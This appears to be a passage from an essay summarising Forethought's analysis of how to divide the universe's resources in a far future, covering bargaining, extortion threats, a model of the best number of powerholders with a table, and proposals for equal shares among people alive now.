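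The timing of a bargain can also matter. Suppose someone's utility is ln x + y/1,000,000, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on a cause. They will spend their first million units on themselves and everything after that on the cause. Before they are rich, a million units for their own use would satisfy most of their wants. Once they are rich, their remaining wants are linear and much harder to satisfy. Forethought notes that Nash bargaining could therefore have very different results now than in a much richer future.

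Great wealth might also lead people to spend more on the good of others, but the evidence so far is weak. Billionaires hold around $16 trillion, according to Forethought. A 5 per cent return on that would be about $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. Also, a cause that can absorb unlimited money, such as a temple or a private collection of galaxies, isn't necessarily a good one.

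Trade also creates opportunities for extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his resources. He loses whether or not he gives in. On views that give great weight to suffering, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Forethought concludes that if nobody could make such threats, bargaining could lead to a mostly good future on bounded views but probably not on linear ones. A singleton could prevent threats more easily than rival states could, though its factions might disagree about which demands count as threats.

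### How many people should hold power

The number of people who control resources affects which views are represented at all. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this with three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use as much of the universe as possible for what is truly good. "Rivals" have equally unlimited but incompatible aims. "Easygoers" care mostly about the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, so others can buy the distant ones cheaply.

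If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With few powerholders, there will probably be neither. Adding more powerholders increases the chance that at least one is a bodhisattva, so the expected share of value rises until it levels off at a half.

*The value of moral diversity* also covers "destroyers", any one of whom could ruin everything. The table shows the expected result with no destroyers and with one per 100,000 people.

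| Powerholders | No destroyers | One destroyer in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost 0% |

With these figures, the best number is about 15,000. If a controller could reliably stop destroyers, it would have no reason to keep the number that low.

More powerholders can also make it easier to fund things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person gets one unit of utility from each unit of resources they spend on their own project, and m from each unit anyone spends on a shared good. If N people agree to contribute one unit each, everyone loses 1 and gains m × N. The agreement leaves everyone better off if N is greater than 1/m, so if m is a thousandth, more than a thousand people must take part.

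Considering these and other effects, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, but warns that this depends heavily on guesses. Its estimates of how common bodhisattvas are range from one person in four to one in a million. Forethought also assumes that powerholders are as different as randomly chosen people, although people who seize power together usually have more in common. The model leaves out fairness and legitimacy, and Forethought thinks the true best number is probably higher.

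A controller could use the model without first deciding whose values are correct, as long as the correct view is likely to be about as common as its competitors. Calling one group "bodhisattvas" implies that we know who is right, but if bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common, swapping the labels leaves every figure in the table the same.

### Equal shares for everyone alive now

One simple proposal is to divide the resources equally among all living humans. Each of eight billion people would get more than a trillion star systems. The group is large enough to include very rare views, since a view held by one person in a million would have about 8,000 supporters. An equal division also gives nobody an advantage for being rich or powerful when it takes place.

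The main objection to dividing resources among everyone alive now is that it would make them oligarchs over everyone born later. If a billion people are eventually born for each person alive now, about one person in a billion will have owned everything at the start, and the rest will depend on what the owners choose to give them. Today's values could become permanent, including mistakes that later generations would have corrected. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that many shares might go to people who have no use for them, would waste them or would use them to do harm.

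Defenders of the proposal can reply that owners who care about future people can provide for them out of their own shares. If a tenth of the owners did so, future people would have 10²¹ star systems, far more than the one solar system that Common-sense utopia needs. Owners who don't share this concern would not have to contribute.

This reply addresses poverty better than it addresses owners' power over the beings they create. The other nine-tenths of the owners could create people or digital minds on their own territory and treat them badly, and other owners' generosity would not protect them. To prevent this, the controller would have to limit what owners may do and guarantee something to every being they create. Each share would then be more like a conditional right to use resources than like private property.

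If the controller promised every future person an equal share of the whole stock, anyone who could easily create people could claim more of it by doing so. The controller could instead divide a small part equally among the living and hold the rest in trust for people who don't yet exist and for views that nobody has thought of yet. If it divided 1 per cent of the stock, each living person would still get about 12 billion star systems, which would satisfy anyone whose wants level off. People with linear wants would have the strongest reason to object, because they would lose almost everything they could have had under full equal shares.
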